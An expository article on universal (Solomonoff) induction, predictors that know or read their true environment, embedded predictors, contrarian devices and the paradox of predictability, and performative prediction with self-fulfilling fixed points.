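# Predictors with access to the true environment, and how the world they model can exploit them

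## What it means for a predictor to have access to the true environment

Sequence prediction is the task of giving a probability for each possible next symbol in a sequence, based on the symbols so far. For example, a predictor that has seen the bits 0, 1, 1, 0 must give a probability that the next bit is 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that classification, regression and most other problems of inference from data can be recast in this form. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that learns any regularity a computer program could produce. Theorists of induction have since compared his predictor with one that already knows how its world works, and thought experiments imagine one that reads the future directly. The last two predictors both have some kind of access to the true environment.

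An environment is a process that generates the predictor's data. Mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol after every possible history. A fair coin, for example, gives heads probability ½ whatever came before. An environment is deterministic if it gives probability 1 to a single symbol at each step, as a deck of cards in a fixed order does. The true environment, written μ, is the one that actually generates the data. A hypothesis ν is a candidate for μ, so it is also an environment. Before any data arrive, the predictor gives each hypothesis a weight, called its prior. The posterior is that weight after the predictor has updated it on the data using Bayes' rule. The predictor's forecast is the average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current weights.

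### Knowing the law, running the program, reading the future

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* distinguishes two reasons such a forecast can be uncertain. The predictor may not know which hypothesis is true, and its weights represent that uncertainty. Or the environment may be noisy, so the forecast remains uncertain even when all the weight is on the right hypothesis. The three grades of access differ in how much of this uncertainty they remove.

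A predictor has access to the true environment when it knows μ, the probability distribution that generates its observations. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls such a predictor "informed". It makes no errors in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it can still be wrong, because it knows only the probabilities of the outcomes. Hutter gives the example of a game with two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colours reversed. The dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule. The informed predictor knows the rule, so it knows which die is in play, but not how the die will land. If it always guesses the likelier colour, it is wrong in one round out of three on average. With a stake of $3 and a payout of $5 for a correct guess, it gains an average of a third of a dollar per round. If it instead guesses each colour at random with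 the probability μ assigns to it, it is wrong in four rounds out of nine and loses money on average.

A predictor may instead be able to run the world's program without being told which program it is. Its hypothesis class contains the true program, and it has unlimited computation to run every candidate. If the world is deterministic, the predictor can compute the future once the data have eliminated the rival candidates. If the world is random, running the program gives only probabilities or a simulated outcome, not the outcome that will actually occur. The informed predictor also needs computation, because someone could have the complete program of a deterministic world and still be unable to compute its billionth bit before that bit arrives. The definition of the informed predictor assumes that this calculation can be done.

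Finally, a predictor may read the actual future. In the dice game it would never be wrong and would gain $2 every round. But it would see only outcomes, not the law that generates them, so a reading of "black" would not reveal whether black had a chance of two in three or one in three, or what would have happened had the dealer picked up the other die. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* describes exact knowledge of μ as the most *prior* information a prediction algorithm can have. Reading the future instead gives the predictor the data themselves ahead of time.

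### Description length and the universal mixture

A predictor that runs every candidate program needs a weight for each one. Solomonoff based these weights on description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program for a hypothesis. A hypothesis ν with description length K(ν) gets the prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. Description lengths depend on the programming language, but changing the language shifts them by at most a constant.

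Rathmanner and Hutter describe the resulting predictor, the universal mixture M, using a random experiment in which a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads coin flips in place of a program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Since the coin flips produce a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), M(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x, excluding programs with superfluous bits at the end. Averaging over random environments ν with weights 2^(−K(ν)) gives the same M up to a constant factor. No computer can evaluate M exactly, but a program can approach its value from below.

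M predicts the next bit after a history x by comparing the total weight of the programs that continue x with 0 to the total weight of those that continue it with 1.

### The dominance inequality and what it guarantees

Everything that theorists can prove about M's accuracy starts from one observation. M(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms belongs to the true environment. Dropping all the others can only make the sum smaller, so

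M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)  for every string x,

again up to a constant factor. This is the dominance inequality. However badly M's other hypotheses do, M never gives the data a probability lower than μ gives them by more than this fixed factor.

Suppose the world is deterministic and a program of 1,000 bits generates it. Then μ(x) is 1 for every x that the world produces, and M(x) is always at least 2^(−1000), because that program alone contributes this much. Suppose also that the predictor always guesses the bit to which M assigns the higher probability. When a guess is wrong, the bit that occurred had at most half of the available weight, so M's probability for the whole sequence falls by at least a factor of two. After 1,001 wrong guesses, M(x) would be at most 2^(−1001), which is below its minimum. The predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however long the world runs.

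The bound is usually stated in terms of the total probability that M places on wrong bits. Let p be the probability that M gave to the bit that occurred. The probability it gave to the wrong bit, 1 − p, is never more than ln(1/p), and the sum of ln(1/p) over all steps is at most 1,000 × ln 2. So the total probability on wrong bits is at most about 693. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state that for any computable sequence with a description of k bits, this total is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. In general, the bound can't be improved much. Hutter notes that for some classes of N hypotheses there is a true environment in which the mixture makes at least log₂ N errors, or 1,000 when N is 2^1000.

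The bound limits the total number of errors but doesn't restrict when they occur. A world can print zeros for a billion steps before turning to something complicated, and most of M's mistakes will then come after the billionth step. Mistakes can also come mostly at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a world that repeatedly shows the same intricate image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The overall bound is useless in practice, but once the image has appeared in full, almost nothing remains to learn, and a bound on future errors that takes the history into account becomes very small.

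The guarantee also applies to the sequence as a whole, not to whichever part interests the user. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a system that must learn to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule for the labels is simple, but the films are not, and the bound depends on the complexity of both together. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that when a computable pattern fixes some bits of an otherwise arbitrary sequence, the sum of M's errors on those bits can grow without limit, though no faster than roughly the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length. The sum of the squared errors stays finite, so the errors do become rare. A user who wants reliable answers to one kind of question therefore cannot rely on the bound merely because those answers follow a short rule.

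### How much the informed predictor gains

In a random world even the informed predictor makes mistakes, so M should be compared with it rather than judged by a raw count of mistakes. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* makes this comparison by using dominance again. The inequality implies that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 for every x, up to an additive constant, so its average over the sequences that μ generates has the same bound. This average is the relative entropy between the two predictors. It is a sum of one term per step, and each term is at least as large as the squared difference between M's forecast and μ's at that step. The squared differences therefore have a finite sum, and with probability 1 M's forecasts converge to those of the informed predictor.

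For wrong guesses, let E be the number that the informed predictor expects to make and H the relative entropy. M then expects to make at most

E + 2H + 2√(E·H)

wrong guesses. Since H has a fixed ceiling, the excess is of the order of √E, which mathematicians write O(√E). Take the dice game with a dealer whose rule makes μ a 1,000-bit environment, so that H is about 693 if one ignores the constant. Over three million rounds the informed predictor makes a million errors, and M makes at most about 54,000 more, an excess of 5.4 per cent. Over three hundred million rounds the excess is at most about half of one per cent. Hutter also works out when M starts to make money in this game: after at most about 229 rounds for each bit of μ's description length, plus a constant.

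So M loses some rounds because it lacks access to the law, but their share of all rounds shrinks towards zero. Both M and the informed predictor keep losing a third of the rounds indefinitely because they lack access to the future. In a deterministic world this second loss disappears, and all three grades of access differ by at most 1,000 guesses.

### Counting odds in bits

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the new data, then rescales all the weights by a common factor. This factor cancels when we compare two hypotheses, so their posterior odds are their prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. Because the priors are powers of two, it is convenient to take base-2 logarithms and add, so that one bit is a factor of two in the odds.

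For example, suppose that under hypothesis A a fair coin flip determines each symbol, and under hypothesis B every symbol is a 1. Suppose also that A takes 10 bits to describe and B takes 15, though real lengths would depend on the programming language. Before any data, the odds favour A by 5 bits, or 32 to 1. Each 1 has probability ½ under A and 1 under B, so observing it moves the odds one bit towards B.

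| Data so far | Lead in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | A by 5 | 32 to 1 for A |
| three 1s | A by 2 | 4 to 1 for A |
| five 1s | none | even |
| fifteen 1s | B by 10 | 1,024 to 1 for B |

A single 0 at any point would eliminate B, because B gave it probability zero.

Suppose two deterministic hypotheses of 20 and 23 bits have both predicted every bit so far. Each has assigned probability 1 to all of the data, so the data don't change the odds between them. The shorter hypothesis is favored by 3 bits, or 8 to 1, until the two disagree about some bit, however many observations come first. If no other hypotheses remain, the predictor then gives probability 8/9 to the shorter one's prediction. Among hypotheses that fit the data perfectly, only description length affects the odds, and a few dozen extra bits are enough to make a hypothesis negligible next to a shorter one.

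### Predictors outside the world and predictors inside it

In Solomonoff's set-up, the predictor and its environment are separate processes. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, notes that only an observation channel connects them. Such a predictor is external, meaning that it is outside the world it models and interacts with that world only through inputs and outputs. An embedded predictor is part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold all of its rules in his head, while Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand, so she has to be smaller than it.

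The proof of dominance requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses. M meets that condition by being larger than any world it considers. Soares examines a scaled-down version that considers only programs up to a certain length that take at most t steps per turn. To run them all, the predictor needs more than t steps per turn. A world that contains this predictor must also take more than t steps per turn, so the predictor does not consider it and assigns probability zero to the world it is in.

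Hutter shows that if the class lacks the true environment μ but contains a substitute whose relative entropy from μ stays below some constant c, the bound still holds with c added to it. But there is no general guarantee that an embedded predictor's class can contain such a substitute.

The other assumption is that the predictor's outputs do not influence the environment. It is easier to miss because it applies to external predictors as well. In the inequality above, μ(x) is the same whatever the predictor outputs. When Hutter extends his results to predictors whose forecasts guide actions, he explicitly requires that the action not affect the environment. Taking an umbrella because of a forecast, for example, does not alter the weather. In his words, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." The comparison between E and E + O(√E) depends on this assumption because it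 counts the mistakes of two predictors on the same data. If the next bit depends on what the predictor has just announced, M and the informed predictor can produce different sequences, and their mistake counts are no longer comparable. Aslanides and colleagues define environments that respond to the outputs of agents that act, by letting the probability of each observation depend on the agent's latest action as well as on the history. The error bounds for passive prediction do not automatically carry over to that setting.

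An external predictor still has outputs that somebody presumably reads, and this can cause trouble in two ways. First, the world can react to the prediction. In the extreme case, it contains a contrarian device, which reads a forecast about itself and does the opposite. Second, the trouble can start inside the hypotheses, because M gives some weight to every program, including programs that simulate whole worlds with reasoning inhabitants. If those inhabitants control the bits that the predictor reads as its forecast, they can offer it a steered hypothesis, which fits all the data so far and then predicts what they want it to predict.

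## Worlds that read a prediction and falsify it

### The contrarian device

The guarantees for M hold only if its forecasts do not influence the data. The simplest world that breaks this condition is a contrarian box that prints bits. In each round, the forecaster enters its probability p that the next bit is 1. The box then prints 1 if p is below ½ and 0 otherwise.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, scores forecasts by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the bit that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for ½ and two bits for ¼. If p is the forecaster's probability that the next bit is 1, the box prints 1 when p is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The forecaster therefore never gives the printed bit a probability above ½, so its loss is at least one bit per round and at least n bits over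 n rounds.

The proof does not depend on where p came from, so knowledge, computing power and experience make no difference. A forecaster with the full wiring diagram knows that entering 0.3 will produce a 1 and that entering 0.8 will produce a 0. But whichever number it enters, the box's response makes that number a bad forecast. Its best option is to enter ½ every time, which loses exactly one bit per round, the same as on a fair coin. The box then prints only zeros, and a bystander who forecasts in private soon loses almost nothing per round.

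The informed predictor is supposed to forecast with μ's own probabilities. Here, under μ, the next bit is 1 with probability 1 if the predictor announces a probability below ½, and with probability 0 otherwise. So the predictor has no probability to report until it has made its announcement, and no announcement equals the probability that results from it.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1 after n bits that included k ones. Its first forecast is ½, so the box prints 0. Its second is ⅓, so the box prints 1. The next forecasts are ½, ⅖, ½ and 3/7, and the box prints 0, 1, 0, 1. The forecaster never gives the bit that appears a probability above ½, even though the bits simply alternate. A better forecaster would detect the alternation, but the box would print a different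 sequence for it.

In 1963 Hilary Putnam used this construction to argue against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to define how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, describes two conditions that Putnam set for an inductive method. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning that after enough confirming instances, the probability it assigns to the next one stays above ½. It should also be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it.

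No computable predictor can detect every computable pattern. For any computable predictor P, we can build an infinite binary sequence one bit at a time by computing P's forecast for the next bit, given the bits so far, and writing down a bit to which P gave a probability of at most ½. The sequence is computable because P and the rule for choosing each bit are computable. But P never gives more than ½ to the bit that comes next, so it fails to detect the pattern.

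One of Putnam's examples of a computable pattern was a law that makes every prime-numbered item red. He argued that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law, so any adequate reconstruction of those methods should be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take the prime-number law seriously. Carnap was interested only in laws of finite span, where each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols immediately before it.

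Putnam also believed that a different method could meet both conditions. A scientist could keep a list of proposed hypotheses and always use the first one that fits the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientist will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that no computer can list all and only the computable hypotheses, so a list that includes all of them has to come from an uncomputable source. If Carnap's methods could use the same source, they would succeed too.

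### Why M learns one device and not another

Suppose a contrarian device compares each forecast of a computable predictor P with ½ and outputs the bit to which P gave the lower probability. P then does no better than a coin in any round. M receives only the bits, and one program can generate the whole sequence by running P and applying the device's rule. If P takes 10,000 bits to describe and the device takes another 200, the error bound for deterministic worlds implies that M makes at most about 10,200 wrong guesses.

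If the device is connected to M instead, it always prints a bit to which M gave probability at most ½. No program generates the resulting sequence, because if one did, M would learn it and M's probability for the correct next bit would approach 1. M's guarantee covers only computable environments, so it does not apply. Because M is uncomputable, a computable world cannot calculate M's forecasts. It can read and falsify them only if something outside the world supplies them.

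If the device is given M's announcements, it needs only a very short program to falsify them. M fails against it because M's hypotheses are programs that print bits without reading those announcements. If we redesigned the hypotheses to read them, M would learn how the device works. M would still incur a loss of at least one bit on each announcement, but it could then make a correct second forecast.

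A theorem in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes this precise. M's probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. The theorem therefore uses a version of M that rescales them to sum to 1. If a computable rule determines certain bits from the bits before them, the rescaled predictor learns to predict those bits, even if an adversary chooses all the others. Suppose we record one extra bit before each of the device's bits, showing whether the announcement was below ½. The device's bit is then a computable function of the record, so the rescaled predictor learns to predict it. Without rescaling, this can fail. Wyeth and Hutter describe a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, yet M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

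Putnam's argument still applies when a predictor's forecasts need only be approximated from below, not computed exactly. Programs can approximate M(x), the probability M gives to a whole string, from below. But M's forecasts are ratios of such probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate them from below. If one could, a second program could print ones until M's probability for another 1 had provably passed ½, then print a 0, and repeat. The probability would pass ½ every time because M learns to expect long runs of ones. The resulting computable sequence would surprise M infinitely often, which contradicts M's guarantee. Approximations to M's forecasts do eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have settled.

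Anyone who acts on an approximate forecast must decide when to stop computing it. If they use a computable rule to decide, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's sequence defeats it. Giving this predictor an oracle for the halting problem, which reports whether any given program ever stops, doesn't help, because a device with the same oracle can construct a sequence that defeats the predictor. Sterkenburg notes that this construction works at every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

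### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers came to the contrarian device through the debate about free will. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the state of every particle, and could calculate the whole future. In 1965 Michael Scriven argued that even in a deterministic world nobody could predict a person who was determined to defy the prediction. In Scriven's version the person isn't told the prediction, but has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, and so works out the prediction and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none.

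David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the person trying to defy it cannot both have enough time, because each must finish a calculation that includes the other's. On their view, the person escapes prediction by calculating faster than the predictor, which can otherwise take the attempt at defiance into account. Human behaviour is therefore not essentially unpredictable, they argued.

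*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a case in which the predictor's speed doesn't matter. At a fixed time, the predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, which the agent reads before acting. The predictor may have perfect information and unlimited computing power. Its prediction P is correct if it equals the agent's action A. But the agent always does the opposite of what the slip predicts (A = not-P), so a correct prediction would require P = not-P.

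Everything in this situation is determined. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution. The agent will then choose 1, and anyone who knows the set-up, including the predictor, can work that out. The predictor still cannot write the correct answer, because if it wrote 1, the agent would choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers explain by counting equations why an external predictor avoids this problem. The laws and the initial state of the world already fix both P and A. An external predictor makes a separate forecast P*, which is not an event in the world, so P* = A can always be satisfied. An embedded predictor has to satisfy P = A with a P that is already fixed, which makes three equations for two unknowns, and these may have no solution. The agent also can't defy the external predictor by working out P* and doing the opposite. All the agent knows about P* is that it equals A, so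 defying it would mean making A equal to not-A.

On this account, Scriven was right that the predictor cannot announce the action, but wrong to infer that the information doesn't imply it. Some predictions can remain true after they are announced. Alvin Goldman imagined a "book of life" that correctly describes a person's whole future even though the person reads it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that some deterministic world might contain such a book, but only if every passage happened to remain true after the person read it.

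Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, adds a reason to doubt that an embedded predictor could ever have the information it needs. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events determines what happens next unless we add that nothing else exists, because an unlisted object could change the forces. A predictor inside the world can keep collecting facts without ever establishing that its list is complete. In relativity, what happens here one second from now can depend on events happening now up to a light-second away, whose signals have not yet reached us.

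This objection counts against Laplace's intelligence as a physical possibility, but it does not resolve the puzzle for an idealised predictor that is assumed to have access. Ismael also discusses a problem that remains even for such a predictor, which is that the prediction is one of the causes of the predicted event. This is the part of the diagnosis that matters here, and it agrees with Rummens and Cuypers.

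Philosophers still disagree about where the paradox comes from. Victor Gijsbers has constructed an example in which the predictor's question is undecidable, meaning that no calculation can settle it, and he argues that undecidability is the source of every version of the paradox. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts the example but rejects the generalisation, because everyone can work out what will happen in the slip of paper case. A predictor that refuses to answer or picks at random has still failed to predict. Rummens also concedes that the external predictor is poorly defined, since it is unclear what powers it may have.

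Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the existing solutions are inadequate. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues instead that the paradox implies nothing about whether deterministic systems are predictable. Part of this disagreement is about the word "predictable". Determinism guarantees that there is a fact about what the agent will do, but the slip of paper shows that there may be no one inside the world who can announce it. This follows from the agent's rule alone, whatever one thinks about free will.

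In practice many predictions have almost no effect on their subject. Rummens and Cuypers point out that astronomers can ignore the gravitational pull of their own calculations on Jupiter. Ismael contrasts such cases with published election forecasts, which affect who turns out to vote, and with the stock market, where people act on one another's predictions.

### When the predictor reads the actual future

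A predictor that reads the device's next bit directly from the future, instead of calculating it, still cannot announce that bit if the device works. A working device prints 1 when the predictor announces 0, and 0 when it announces 1, so the announcement is false in either case.

This leaves three possibilities. The predictor may read the bit correctly and keep it secret, for example in an envelope that nobody opens until afterwards. It may read that it will announce 0 and the device will print 1, and then announce 0 anyway. Or it may announce the truth in a world where the device happens to break down.

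The last case resembles a puzzle about time travel. Ismael borrows an example from the philosopher John Earman, in which a rocket can fire a probe into the past. A safety switch stops the rocket from firing if a sensor has already detected the probe's return. If the rocket fires, the probe returns and prevents the firing. If it does not fire, no probe returns, so the switch does not stop it. A consistent history exists only if something else goes wrong, just as someone who travels back to kill their own grandfather must slip on a banana peel or have the gun jam. Truthful announcements to a contrarian device would require similar accidents every time, all built into the world's initial conditions.

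Reading the future removes every source of error except the device's ability to read the announced prediction and make it false. The predictor can therefore see the right answer and still be wrong once it announces it.

### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), David Wolpert generalises the argument to any device that answers questions about the world, whether by prediction, observation or memory. He represents a device by two functions of the world's complete history. One gives the device's setup, including the question it is set to answer, and the other gives its conclusion, yes or no. To infer a yes-or-no fact, the device must have, for each question about that fact, a setup that guarantees a correct conclusion in every history where that setup occurs.

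The device cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?", because a correct answer would have to be yes exactly when it was no. So every device has at least one fact it cannot infer. The argument does not depend on determinism, computability or any particular laws of physics.

A contrarian device reads the predicting device's answer and always sets its own bit to the opposite. The fact in this proof, which concerns the predicting device's own answer, then becomes a fact about the contrarian device's bit, so it is a less harmless exception than it may seem.

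Wolpert also proves that two devices whose setups we can choose independently cannot both infer each other's conclusions, however much information they have. If they could, we could set the first to answer "Will the second answer yes?" and the second to answer "Will the first answer no?" For both to be correct, the first would have to give the same answer as the second, while the second would have to give the opposite answer to the first, which is impossible.

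### What a forecaster gains by randomising

A forecaster might aim for calibration, which is a less demanding standard than log loss. Calibration means that, for example, in the rounds where the forecaster announces about a 30 per cent chance of a 1, about 30 per cent of the bits are 1. This takes little insight, since someone who always announces a 50 per cent chance of rain is calibrated in a town where it rains every other day.

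In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), Oakes showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. Philip Dawid, commenting on the paper that same year, gave a short proof using the contrarian device, in which the next bit is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The frequency of ones is then 100 per cent in rounds with forecasts below ½ and zero in the rest, so every group of similar forecasts is wrong by about 50 percentage points or more. Sterkenburg quotes Dawid's conclusion that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction.

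Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can restore calibration by drawing each forecast at random. The world's next bit may depend on the full history and the odds of every possible draw, but not on the current draw itself.

One rule of this kind sorts forecasts into ten ranges, from 0–10 per cent up to 90–100 per cent. For each range, the forecaster looks at the past rounds when its forecast fell there and checks whether the frequency of ones was also in that range. If some range passes this test, or has never been used, the forecaster announces a number from it. Otherwise every range has had either too many ones or too few. Since the lowest range can't have had too few and the highest can't have had too many, some range with too many must lie directly below one with too few, and the forecaster chooses between these two at random.

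For example, suppose the 40–50 range has had 30 more ones than its upper limit allows, and the 50–60 range has had 10 fewer than its lower limit requires. The forecaster picks the lower range with probability ¼ and the upper range with probability ¾. If the next bit is 1, the lower range's error of 30 grows by half a unit if that range was picked, and otherwise the upper range's error of 10 shrinks by half a unit. A 0 has the opposite effect. Since ¼ × 30 equals ¾ × 10, the expected change in the sum of the squared errors is almost zero whichever bit the world produces, and the sum grows by at most one per round on average. After a million rounds, the typical error in any range is at most about a thousand, or a tenth of one per cent of all rounds.

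Calibration does not imply accuracy, however. The world can compute the average probability that the possible draws give to each bit and choose a bit whose average is at most ½. Because log loss is convex, the expected loss is at least the loss of that average forecast, which is at least one bit. Randomising therefore does not reduce the minimum log loss. It does help a forecaster who has to guess 0 or 1. The device can make every deterministic guess wrong, but a guess made by flipping a hidden coin is right half the time on average.

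Randomising a forecast works only if the draw stays hidden, because a device that reads the announced number before it acts can falsify a random forecast as easily as any other. Randomness generated inside a deterministic world may not stay hidden. Rummens notes that a predictor with complete knowledge of the world would know the algorithm behind a supposedly random choice. For embedded agents, Wyeth and Hutter favour a different use of randomness, the reflective oracle, which randomises its answers to keep them consistent even when the machines it describes can consult it.

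### A copy of the predictor inside the world

An embedded predictor can meet a contrarian device even if it never announces its predictions. *Embedded Agency* points out that an environment much larger than an agent may contain copies of it. Suppose an inductor, a program that learns to predict from data, runs on one computer and keeps its forecasts in a locked file. On another computer, an adversary runs an exact copy on the same data, gets the same forecast, and then supplies a next bit to which that forecast gave probability at most ½. This is Scriven's version of the paradox with a program in place of the person.

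Lewis and Richardson's point about speed applies here, but it gives the inductor little protection. The adversary's copy takes as long to run as the original, plus the time for one comparison. If a new bit is due every hour and each forecast takes forty minutes, the adversary has twenty minutes left for the comparison. If the inductor uses the whole hour, the adversary can run the copy on a faster computer.

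The resulting sequence is computable, and its description is only slightly longer than the inductor's code. M could learn it from outside, but the embedded inductor cannot, however much data it collects, because each bit depends on its latest forecast. If the inductor learns that a copy of it exists and revises its forecasts, the copy revises them in the same way. An inductor that always guesses the likelier bit is wrong in every round, except when it gives both bits equal probability, while an outsider who guesses by flipping a coin is right about half the time.

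Random guesses would help the inductor only if the adversary's copy of it could not reproduce them. A pseudorandom generator computes its output from a starting number called a seed, so it does not help if the adversary has copied the seed too. If the inductor used a physical source of randomness that the copy did not share, the adversary would know the odds of each guess but not the guess itself, and the inductor could do as well as a stranger guessing by coin flip.

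## Predictions that stay true after they are announced

The contrarian device is an extreme case. Most audiences react only partly to a forecast. Some voters desert a candidate whom the polls show far ahead, and some depositors withdraw their savings when a newspaper warns of a bank run, but others ignore the news. When the reaction is only partial, an announced prediction may still come true.

If the forecaster announces probability p for an event, the world's reaction gives the event probability f(p). An announcement is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is still correct after the world has reacted to it. A predictor with access to the true environment knows f, so it can look for a fixed point and announce it.

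### Why a fixed point usually exists

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, responded to the worry that publishing a forecast of a social event must make it false. Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). All three concluded that if people's reaction is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

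For a single event, the proof is short. Let f(p) be the event's actual probability when the forecaster announces p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p, and that p is a fixed point. For forecasts over several outcomes, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) derives the same conclusion from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Simon had also used.

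The theorem does not apply to the contrarian device because the device's f jumps from 1 to 0 at ½ without taking any value in between. It would apply if the device misread each announcement by up to one percentage point in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The probability of printing a 1 would then fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the announcement rose from 0.49 to 0.51. An announcement of ½ would be exactly right, though no more useful than a forecast for a coin toss.

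Large audiences smooth the reaction in a similar way. If each of 10,000 voters changes sides at a different published figure, the vote share moves in steps of 0.01 percentage points, and some forecast will be correct to within about one step. The reaction is far from continuous when one person decides the outcome, or when the forecaster may announce only "yes" or "no", as on the slip of paper in Rummens and Cuypers's example.

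### One fixed point or several

Suppose that warnings of an accident make people more careful, so that when a forecaster announces a probability p, the actual probability is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The accident then has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the forecaster calls it impossible, and a 40 per cent chance if the forecaster calls it certain. Setting 0.9 − 0.5p equal to p gives 1.5p = 0.9, so the only fixed point is 0.6.

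A forecaster who doesn't know f can find this number by trial and error. If the forecaster announces 0.9, accidents happen 45 per cent of the time. Announcing 0.45 next changes the frequency to 0.675, and announcing each new frequency in turn gives 0.5625 and then about 0.619. Each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, because the slope of f is −0.5. If the slope were steeper than −1, each correction near the fixed point would overshoot by more than the last, and the forecaster would never settle there.

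Now suppose people tend to go along with the forecast, and f(p) = p²(3 − 2p). This curve is S-shaped. It lies below the announcement when p is between 0 and ½, and above it when p is between ½ and 1. Setting f(p) equal to p and collecting terms gives

p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0,

so the fixed points are 0, ½ and 1.

The fixed point at ½ is unstable because the slope of f there is 1.5, so each round of correction multiplies a small error by about 1.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.51 sees a frequency of 0.515, announces that, sees about 0.522, and after twelve rounds is announcing more than 99.9 per cent, while one who starts at 0.49 ends up near zero. The instability matters little for a single announcement, because 0.51 is wrong by only half a percentage point, but a forecaster who keeps revising the number based on results will not stay at ½ for long.

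### Knowing the environment does not select the announcement

In the S-shaped case, a predictor with perfect knowledge of f knows that it can announce 0, ½ or 1 and be right whichever it picks. No fact about the environment makes one of these more correct than the others. Looking into the future does not identify one either, because the future depends on what the predictor announces. The predictor needs another rule to choose a fixed point, and that rule determines whether the event happens.

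Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that uses an AI system to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run. In their example, the reaction function has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the system always reports the lowest fixed point, ten out of a hundred such banks suffer a run, and if it always reports the highest, ninety do. Someone who checked the forecasts against the results would find both systems perfectly calibrated.

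An honest predictor can still have power over the world. In the accident example, the requirement to be correct allows only one prediction. In the bank example it allows three, with very different consequences, and whoever writes the selection rule chooses among them, perhaps without noticing. For example, a programmer protects the bank by making the search start from zero and stop at the first solution, but probably ruins it by making the search go downwards from 1.

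### Performative prediction

In machine learning, the selection often happens through retraining. For example, a lender fits a model to past borrowers and uses its forecasts to set interest rates. The rates affect who defaults, and the lender fits the next model to the new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this feedback in general terms. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and a model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Users of a stable model have no reason to retrain it. Its predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, whereas an ordinary model is calibrated only against past outcomes.

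A performatively optimal model, by contrast, has the lowest loss after accounting for its influence on the data. A model can reach low loss by forecasting well or by making the world easier to forecast, so the optimal model need not be stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved necessary and sufficient conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model whose loss is close to the minimum. The two worked cases above show why conditions are needed. Retraining reaches 0.6 from any starting point in the accident example, but in the S-shaped example it reaches either 0 or 1, depending on where it starts.

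*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that algorithms with low regret reach performative stability without the earlier conditions. Regret is the amount by which an algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight, and many standard learning methods keep it low. Because the result is unconditional, it must cover the contrarian device, for which no single announcement is stable. In that case, only the algorithm's varying predictions taken together can be stable, much as the randomised forecaster in the previous section was calibrated over many rounds but not in each one.

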